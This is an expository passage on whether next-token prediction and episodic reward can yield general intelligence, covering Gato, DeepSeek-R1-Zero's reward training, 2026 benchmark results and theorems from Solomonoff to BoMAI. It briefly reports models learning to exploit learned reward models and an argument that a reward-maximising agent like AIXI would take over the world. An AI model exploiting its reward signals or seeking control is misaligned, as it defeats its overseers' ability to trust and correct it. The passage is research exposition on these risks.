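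Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of an expert system for that task. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. In 23 Atari games, it did at least as well as the average person. On a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, it passed 80% on 35 but 90% on only three. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions, it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two systems trained only on that level.

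Gato, a single network, could perform hundreds of tasks respectably, though usually not as well as the specialists. There is little sign that learning some tasks made it better at others. A version trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44 games, and *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks. A larger network might have done better. These scores come from tasks in Gato's training data, so they are evidence of wide coverage but say little about how well it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

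Gato's loss contains no reward, but its training depended on reward. The demonstrations for its simulated control tasks came from specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning in its own environment. The researchers found it effective to keep only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert's. Next-token prediction then combined the specialists' behaviour in one network.

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a later agent, GEA, built on a language model that also handles images. After supervised training on demonstrations, GEA was capable but rarely coped well with mistakes, because the data were not varied enough. This weakness is typical of imitation, since experts seldom get into bad positions and so don't often demonstrate how to recover from them. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes and can learn from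 them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reward for correct answers

Reasoning models are pretrained language models trained further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published after peer review, describes the best-documented case. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It skipped the usual earlier stage of training on worked solutions.

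Each episode is one question and one response, and two equally weighted rules determine the reward. The accuracy rule checks the final answer against the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code on a set of tests. The format rule checks that the model has put its reasoning between the designated markers. Neither rule assesses the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score responses because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale training.

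The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of responses, and the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then makes the first and last answers more probable and the other two less probable. It does this by raising the group's average of

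min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

where ρ_i is the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits how far one update can go. If ε were 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage would bring no further gain once it had become 20% more probable. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, makes this a weak restraint. The researchers also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

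Training assigns a single advantage value to the whole response, including any wrong turns on the way to a correct answer. Only averaging over many attempts separates the helpful steps from the rest, as with AlphaZero's game results.

The formula also makes rare successes count heavily. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. If the model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups will contain at least one correct answer. If its chance is one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 will. This kind of training can therefore begin only where pretraining has already made success reasonably likely.

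R1-Zero started training with 15.6% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million responses, its accuracy had risen to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers had it answer each problem repeatedly and took the most common answer. Both later scores are well above the average for human competitors.

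The responses also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. The reward rules did not directly favor length or reconsidering, but both helped the model reach correct answers. When the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run, accuracy and response length both jumped, which they attribute to the change. They had no parallel run with the old limit, but their explanation is plausible because a response cut off before its final answer gets no reward for accuracy.

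R1-Zero was much less impressive at writing and at answering open-ended factual questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. To address these problems, DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating the two kinds of training. The model first learned from thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, then from reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the next stage was supervised training on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of the model's own responses with material unrelated to reasoning.

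The last stage of R1's training was reinforcement learning, with rules to score reasoning problems and reward models to score helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer. Automatic checks work better for equations than for essays, so R1 could handle a wide range of tasks only with data and judgements that the original two rules could not supply.

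### The record up to December 2026

Progress since R1 has been easiest to see in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

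Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, with expert-level questions across the sciences and humanities. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's claim that its Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 74.2% with tools. Because the model had tools, the score reflects what it could find or calculate as well as what it had learned.

OpenAI has published MedChemBench, a set of 99 questions about the chemistry of drug discovery. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, scored 84.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 58.2%, according to the Japanese news digest FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). A 26-point gap on 99 questions is too large to attribute to chance. But OpenAI wrote the test and trained the models, so an independent result would be stronger evidence.

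AI models have also progressed at the kind of physical work that Gato attempted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is a narrow task, but a real factory is a harder setting than a benchmark.

New models now arrive too quickly for outsiders to examine each one closely. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between October 7 and November 18, including three members of Google's Gemini 4 family besides Argon. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led an independent test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. The index combines several benchmarks, but their questions have known answers, which makes them the easiest tasks to turn into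 reinforcement learning episodes.

### What developers disclose about training

Early papers disclosed a fair amount about training. Brown and colleagues gave the size and structure of every GPT-3 model, and Reed and colleagues listed Gato's datasets and each one's share of training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's reward rules, group size and number of steps.

Information about the newest commercial models is mostly useful to customers. TecAdmin's entry for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gives its price, the amount of text it accepts and its knowledge cutoff date. OpenAI's loss figures are an exception. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that leading developers usually treat such data as trade secrets and that no comparable figures are available from other companies. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to argue that developers should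 agree on training limits based partly on loss.

OpenAI's post does not give the size of the models, the amount of text or computing power used to train each one, or how much reinforcement learning followed. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. The post also doesn't list the reinforcement learning tasks, so outsiders can't tell what they covered, and this matters more for judging generality. If the tasks included thousands of drug-chemistry problems with automatic checks, GPT-6.2 Astra's MedChemBench score shows that the method works in another domain, but if they covered only mathematics and code, the same score would be evidence of a general system.

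### Dividing the credit

Pachocki gives pretraining most of the credit for a model's abilities. He says prediction creates these abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

OpenAI's own figures can also support the opposite emphasis, on what comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's products improved a great deal. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

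*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The breakthroughs in mathematics that Pachocki describes came in this second period. Pretraining seems to have gone from a minor contributor to a major one.

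The flat stretch may be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's software splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1/64. If the first splits it into three tokens and the second into two longer ones, their average losses are 2 and 3 bits per token. The second model looks worse although it predicts the passage equally well. Such a change could have hidden real progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

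Measuring abilities instead of loss doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power during use and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, reinforcement learning improved performance mainly where developers applied it, though the limit on attempts may also have kept the models from using their extra computing power.

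The evidence therefore supports crediting prediction and episodic reward together, but not either one alone. R1-Zero's 62-point gain came from reward, but the same procedure applied to a network with random weights would have found no correct answers to reinforce. GPT-3 shows that prediction alone can produce considerable breadth, but it performed far below current systems, all of which seem to have had further training. OpenAI's loss curve can't be used to divide the credit, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both change at once along it. That would require experiments that vary the pretraining while holding the reinforcement learning fixed, and then the reverse, at something like the scale of GPT-6.

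## What has been proved about prediction and episodic reward

Commercial developers mix prediction and reward so thoroughly that their models can't show what either could achieve alone. Theorists can study the two separately because they can assume unlimited data or computing power. Their results mainly concern the claim that these objectives are enough, in principle, to produce general intelligence. How much a theorem supports the claim that they are enough in practice depends on its assumptions.

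### What a perfect next-token predictor would know

The chain rule of probability implies that the next-token losses on a text add up to the loss on the whole text. So a model that gives the right probability to every next token after every possible beginning also gives the right probability to every complete document. In principle, someone could use it to calculate how often a story with a given opening ends in a wedding.

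Although the objective scores one token at a time, it rewards looking ahead. Suppose a sentence begins "She took a bite of", and the writer will go on to mention an apple with probability 0.3 or a pear with probability 0.7. The next word is then "an" with probability 0.3 or "a" with probability 0.7. A model that gives the two words equal probability has an average loss of 0.69, in natural logarithms. The right probabilities reduce the loss to 0.61, the lowest possible. The model needs an estimate of the noun to predict the article well, so training on the article also improves its estimate of the noun that follows.

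The same reasoning applies over longer distances. If a chess player gives up her queen because she has seen a checkmate five moves later, a model that can find the checkmate will give the sacrifice a higher probability. But the model gains from looking ahead only as far as the player did. A perfect predictor of club players' games would also reproduce their blunders, as often as the players make them.

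The argument also applies only to text that somebody might write. A prompt with zero probability in the training distribution contributes nothing to the loss, so a model with the lowest possible loss could respond to it in any way. This matters because general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

The chain rule describes a perfect predictor but doesn't show that anything could learn to be one. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that can learn any pattern a computer could generate. The method is based on a general-purpose computer that takes random coin flips as its program, where M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so M favours strings that short programs can produce.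 *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives M(x) as roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest description of x. The predicted probability of a next symbol is M of the string with that symbol added, divided by M of the string so far.

This method's total error is limited, however long the sequence is. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. Coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−1000), so M gives the whole sequence at least that probability. By the chain rule, the losses on all the symbols add up to at most 1,000 bits. Whenever M gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the general limit on total loss as K(μ) ln 2, in natural logarithms,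 where μ is the source of the sequence.

If the source is partly random, even a perfect predictor will often be surprised, so the theorem limits the gap between M's probabilities and the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* reports Solomonoff's proof that the expected sum of the squared gaps is finite, with a limit set by the complexity of the source. M's predictions therefore approach those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the result from bits to any finite alphabet, which would include a language model's tokens.

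The theorem assumes that the source's probabilities are computable. It limits only the average total error, so later errors are small for most sequences but not necessarily for all. A more serious problem is that no computer can calculate M exactly. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff later showed that any predictor with the same guarantee must also be incomputable. Although nobody can build the predictor, the original theorem strongly supports the in-principle claim, because it implies that next-symbol prediction can learn any computable pattern.

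### Learning any program from its written steps

A more recent theorem is about a learner that a computer can run. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any efficiently computable function, provided that its training text spells out the steps of the calculation. The predictor is linear, meaning it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far and outputs the highest-scoring one.

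A linear predictor that must answer immediately cannot compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits, x_1 and x_2, is 1. It can if it writes one intermediate token first. This token, a, is 1 if x_1 + x_2 is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The predictor then answers 1 if x_1 + x_2 − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For inputs of 1 and 0, a is 0 and the sum is 1, so the answer is 1. For two 1s, a is 1 and the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so the answer is 0. For two 0s, the sum and the answer are also 0. Each step uses only a weighted sum, but writing down a turns the first sum into a 0 or 1, which lets the two steps together compute a function that one step cannot.

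Any efficient program can be rewritten as a circuit of such steps, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the program's running time. A predictor that writes one token per step can therefore carry out the whole program. Learning is also easy, because the training text gives the correct value of every intermediate token and so divides the task into many simple linear problems. Malach notes that no algorithm can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and final answers alone.

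Malach tested the idea by training a network with 775 million weights on fully worked examples of four-digit multiplication. The network had no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on particular earlier tokens. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, while GPT-4 had scored 5.3% on the same task in another group's test. GPT-4 wasn't trained specifically for this task, so the results don't compare the two models' general ability. They do show that a simple network can learn to multiply four-digit numbers accurately when its training text includes every step.

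Malach concludes that if some computer program would amount to general intelligence, a next-token predictor could in theory learn it from the right data. That data is hard to get, because his proof creates the training text by simulating the target program, which someone must therefore already have. The nearest thing to such a program is a human being, and people write down only a fraction of their thinking. Textbooks, for example, usually give the finished proof without the failed attempts. Rewarding DeepSeek-R1-Zero for correct answers partly got around this problem by leading it to produce useful steps of its own, but Malach's theorem doesn't cover that kind of learning.

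### BoMAI: general intelligence with an episodic objective

The closest counterpart for episodic reward is a theorem about Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter based BoMAI on AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent. AIXI plans to maximise reward using a form of Solomonoff's prediction. In a later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), they argue that AIXI would take over the world if it could, to secure maximum reward for the rest of its existence.

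BoMAI's episodes are meant to remove that incentive. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time the agent can affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise.

BoMAI assigns a probability to each of a vast set of hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It updates these probabilities on its entire interaction history. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable hypothesis and works out which policy would earn the most reward before the episode ends. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. It is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so.

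Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. More exactly, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin, however small, in only finitely many episodes. The result holds whatever the operator chooses to reward, so they describe this performance as human-level intelligence and say that BoMAI could be called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). They suspect that BoMAI would far outperform people, because it would draw every possible inference from its observations, but they have not proved this.

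The theorem assumes that the true description of the world and the mentor's true behaviour are both among BoMAI's hypotheses, with probabilities above zero. One way to ensure this is to include every computable hypothesis, but then BoMAI has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm ["not remotely tractable"].

Even with this assumption, the guarantee only compares BoMAI with what the mentor would earn from the same point in the history. If an earlier mistake has ruined BoMAI's prospects, BoMAI need only do as well as the mentor could from there. The guarantee also covers reward rather than success at the task. If the task is to propose a research programme, the operator must score the proposal before leaving the room, when nobody yet knows whether the research will work.

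BoMAI has an episodic objective, but it uses observations from one episode to update its hypotheses in the next. By contrast, AdA, the DeepMind agent trained in XLand, lost everything it had learned about a task when the episode ended. The theorem therefore supports the claim that an episodic objective suffices in principle, but not that it suffices when learning is confined to a training stage that ends before use.

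### Whether reward is enough

BoMAI can perform only tasks that an operator can express as rewards. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed the broader "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger benefits from recognising nuts, remembering where it buried them and anticipating what other squirrels will do. Under the hypothesis, language, imitation and general intelligence would arise in the same way in an agent whose surroundings made them useful. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes the hypothesis and then disputes it.

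This is a conjecture, and it goes further than the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which concerns only whether rewards can express every goal. It also offers limited support for short episodes. According to Vamplew and colleagues, Silver and his co-authors expect an agent to learn to generalise through ongoing interaction with a single complex environment. That is closer to a continuing task than to a million separate games.

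Vamplew and colleagues accept that reward can produce intelligence but deny that a scalar reward (a single number) is enough. Most real decisions involve several objectives, and the obvious way to combine them, a weighted sum, rules out some reasonable choices. Suppose three taxi routes have speed and safety scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced route's weighted sum is 4 and at least one other route's is 5 or more, so the balanced route never ranks first. But a passenger who cares most about the worse of the two scores would choose that route.

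This example counts against weighted sums rather than scalar reward itself, because a designer could use the lower of the two scores as the reward. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some strict rankings, in which no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety.

They also argue that an agent that sees only its total reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change, whereas one that sees the reward's components can learn about each separately. This challenges generality more directly, but it doesn't apply to every agent with a scalar reward. XLand's agent was trained on a scalar reward, yet it could switch goals mid-episode because it received the goal as an input.

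Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is also mixed. People and animals have many drives, such as pain and hunger, that work on different timescales, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that these cannot be reduced to one signal. Yet they also describe evolution as optimising for a single objective, reproductive fitness. If so, optimising for one objective has produced creatures with many drives. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats the objection to scalar reward but concedes that non-scalar rewards are complex to design.

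### Goals that a reward cannot express

A separate objection concerns Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies best and every other policy worse. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is just the agent's position.

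A smaller case shows why. An agent passes through two rooms and must press a different button in each, either left then right or right then left. Suppose both correct sequences are worth 10. Together they use all four rewards, one for each button in each room, so the four rewards add up to 20. The two incorrect sequences, left-left and right-right, use the same four rewards, so their values also add up to 20, and at least one of them must be worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards can make both correct sequences better than both incorrect ones.

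Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones.

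The usual remedy is to put more information into the state. If the second room's state records which button the agent pressed in the first, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button solves the problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. They begin with four standard conditions from decision theory:

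- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: if one option is best, another worst and a third in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third.

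If preferences meet these conditions, a number u can represent the value of each history, and the reward for a step can simply be the increase in u. The rewards then add up to the value of the whole history. However, each reward may depend on everything that came before. A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which amounts to

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, and setting it to zero can represent the end of an episode. Nothing after that step then affects the value. So even if every goal could be written as a reward, an episodic objective could express only goals that don't depend on what happens after the episode.

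Some goals that seem reasonable fail Bowling and colleagues' conditions. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximize profit while keeping its average risk within a limit. Route A earns 1 with risk exactly at the limit, while route B earns 2 but exceeds the limit by 1, so the firm prefers A. Route C earns nothing, and its risk is 1 below the limit. An even mixture of B and C earns 1 on average and meets the limit, while an even mixture of A and C earns only 0.5. The firm therefore prefers the mixture with B even though it prefers A to B, which violates independence.

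Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that satisfy their conditions, so they neither confirm it for all goals nor refute it. Readers who find limits on average risk sensible can treat the firm's goal as a counterexample, while those who regard independence as part of rationality can reject the goal. Their dispute is about which goals a reward can express. Refuting the in-principle claim would require identifying an ability, such as planning or learning from examples, that reward could not produce, and none of these proofs does so.

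### Why general agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* examines what any sufficiently general agent must have learned, however it was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P, which are the chances that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. They prove that an agent that is reliably competent at enough multi-step goals has such a model encoded in its policy.

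The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input. A goal may require up to n sub-goals in order, and may offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues show that someone who observes only the agent's choices can then recover each transition probability with an error of at most

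√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The error is then at most about 0.14 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle goals with 1,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model, provided that its success rate isn't too far below the best possible.

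The method gives the agent either-or choices. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can aim to have the door open at most 20 times in 100 presses, or more than 20 times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than 20", but if the threshold is 40, it chooses "at most 40". The threshold at which its choice switches reveals its estimate of the probability, even if nothing in the agent's design looks like a model.

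The researchers also tried a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes places no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal for every goal about the very next state. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. For example, an agent that always presses the better of two buttons may not know whether that button works 10% or 90% of the time.

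The theorem shows that agents with immediate goals don't need a world model, but they may still have one, so it doesn't rule out next-token training producing one. It also concerns agents that output actions, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. A perfect next-token predictor has the exact probability of every possible next token, so it has a one-step model of text, although that is not the same as a model of the physical world. The result doesn't apply to episodic training in general, because an episode can contain goals with many steps.

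The main theorem gives some reason to hope that simple episodes can produce general systems. The proof assumes competence at only a small set of composite goals, and the model that this competence requires could in principle support many other tasks. But the theorem assumes a competent agent and doesn't show that any training objective will produce one. Richens and colleagues also caution that they prove only that the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that an agent that can't learn an accurate model in advance will have to do some of its learning as it acts, as the big world hypothesis also implies.

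### Finite data, finite computing power and gradient descent

Solomonoff's limit on errors is strong when the source has a short description. Human writing depends on the people who write and on everything they write about, so its source may be very complex. If the shortest description were 10^15 bits long, the theorem would allow 10^15 poor predictions, and a predictor could meet this guarantee and still predict every token of a smaller training set badly. BoMAI's theorem gives even less information about how much data is needed, because "finitely many" bad episodes could mean ten or ten trillion.

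The less help a learner gets from its data, the more computing power it needs. Solomonoff's predictor needs no worked examples, but no computer can run it. Malach's predictor takes little computing power to train, but its training data must show every step. Language models fall between the two, with large but finite computing power and text that shows some of the steps. None of these theorems establishes how capable a learner in that position can become.

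Even if the data contain enough information and the network is large enough to represent the solution, training may not find it. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. Malach discusses a problem in which the input is a string of n bits and the answer is 1 if a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is simple to state and compute, but when the training examples contain only inputs and answers, variants of gradient descent need on the order of 2^n steps to learn it, or about 10^15 for 50 bits. A guess at the subset that is nearly right usually predicts no better than chance, so the loss provides almost no information about how to adjust the weights.

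When the steps are written out, a linear predictor can learn the problem efficiently and needs only about log n intermediate tokens to compute the answer. Malach also shows that learning is slower when the text skips steps. If each step combines k bits, the number of intermediate tokens is roughly n/k, but the time needed to learn a step by gradient descent grows roughly as (n/k)^k. For 60 bits, ignoring constants, going from two bits per step to six cuts the number of tokens from 30 to 10 but raises the learning time from about 900 units to about a million.

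Much human writing skips steps. A doctor's notes may record the symptoms and the diagnosis but little of the reasoning between them. By the chain rule, a model that fills such gaps correctly will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. But this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a model, and on some simple tasks next-token training has produced the wrong predictor.

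## Experiments on what next-token training learns and fails to learn

The best-known objection to next-token prediction is that small errors add up. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)^n of being entirely right. If e is 0.01, that probability is 37% for a text of 100 tokens and 13% for 200. For any e above 0, a long enough text will almost certainly contain an error.

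### Do errors compound?

LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes. A transformer can use everything it has already written, and there is evidence that its error rate sometimes falls partway through a text. The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole answer wrong, but a model can correct a mistake by redoing the step, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do. Some tasks, such as multiplication, do fail if a single digit is wrong and left uncorrected, but an essay can still be good with an odd choice of word in it.

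Even if errors were independent and any one of them ruined the task, a small gain in accuracy per step would let a model finish much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the length of task a model could finish at a given accuracy per step. At 99%, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and at 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The paper also reports that the accuracy of real models is not constant from step to step.

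In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured how accuracy falls with length. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks with one right answer each, such as reversing a list or working through a chain of multiplications and additions. The independent-error formula did not fit the results well.

They propose instead that the same slight inaccuracies in attention recur at token after token, so the errors are correlated. The model outputs a wrong token once the accumulated inaccuracy crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

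1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with LeCun's formula, with r chosen so that the two agree at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors, 1% each | Correlated errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.5% |

With correlated errors, accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops more steeply. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted many of the results closely, though it was off in some cases and failed completely in one. LeCun was right that longer outputs are harder to get entirely correct, at least on tasks like these, but a model's single-token error rate is a poor guide to how long a task it can manage.

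Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the compounding argument assumes an accurate next-token predictor. A model that gets 99% of steps right has largely learned the task, and a program that checked the model's work and backed up after mistakes might make it reliable. They looked for a task on which next-token training never produces an accurate predictor, so such a program would not help.

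### The star graph

The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the centre as the start and the end of one arm as the goal. The model must write out the path between them.

Suppose one arm runs 5→8→2→6→1, the other runs 5→3→9→4→7, and the goal is 7. The right answer is 5, 3, 9, 4, 7. The only difficult choice is after 5, where the model must pick 3 over 8, because each node after that has only one outward link. Working backwards from the goal makes this choice easy, since only 4 leads to 7, only 9 leads to 4, and only 3 leads to 9.

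Next-token training leads the model away from this solution. At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts 9, the 3 is already in its input, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 3. It can get 4 and 7 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

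Once a model has learned the cheat, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work backwards. Only the choice between 3 and 8 still requires working backwards, and the loss on that choice provides little guidance. The model must trace three links in a row, and one wrong step makes its answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations at each step, only one combination in 1,000 would reduce the loss. Malach's task, which depends on a secret subset of bits, is hard to learn by gradient descent for much the same reason.

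The researchers used 200,000 graphs of each kind to train three networks: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They tested the networks on new graphs of the same size and shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that each network got entirely right. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, whole path at once | GPT-2 Large, path reversed |
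|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
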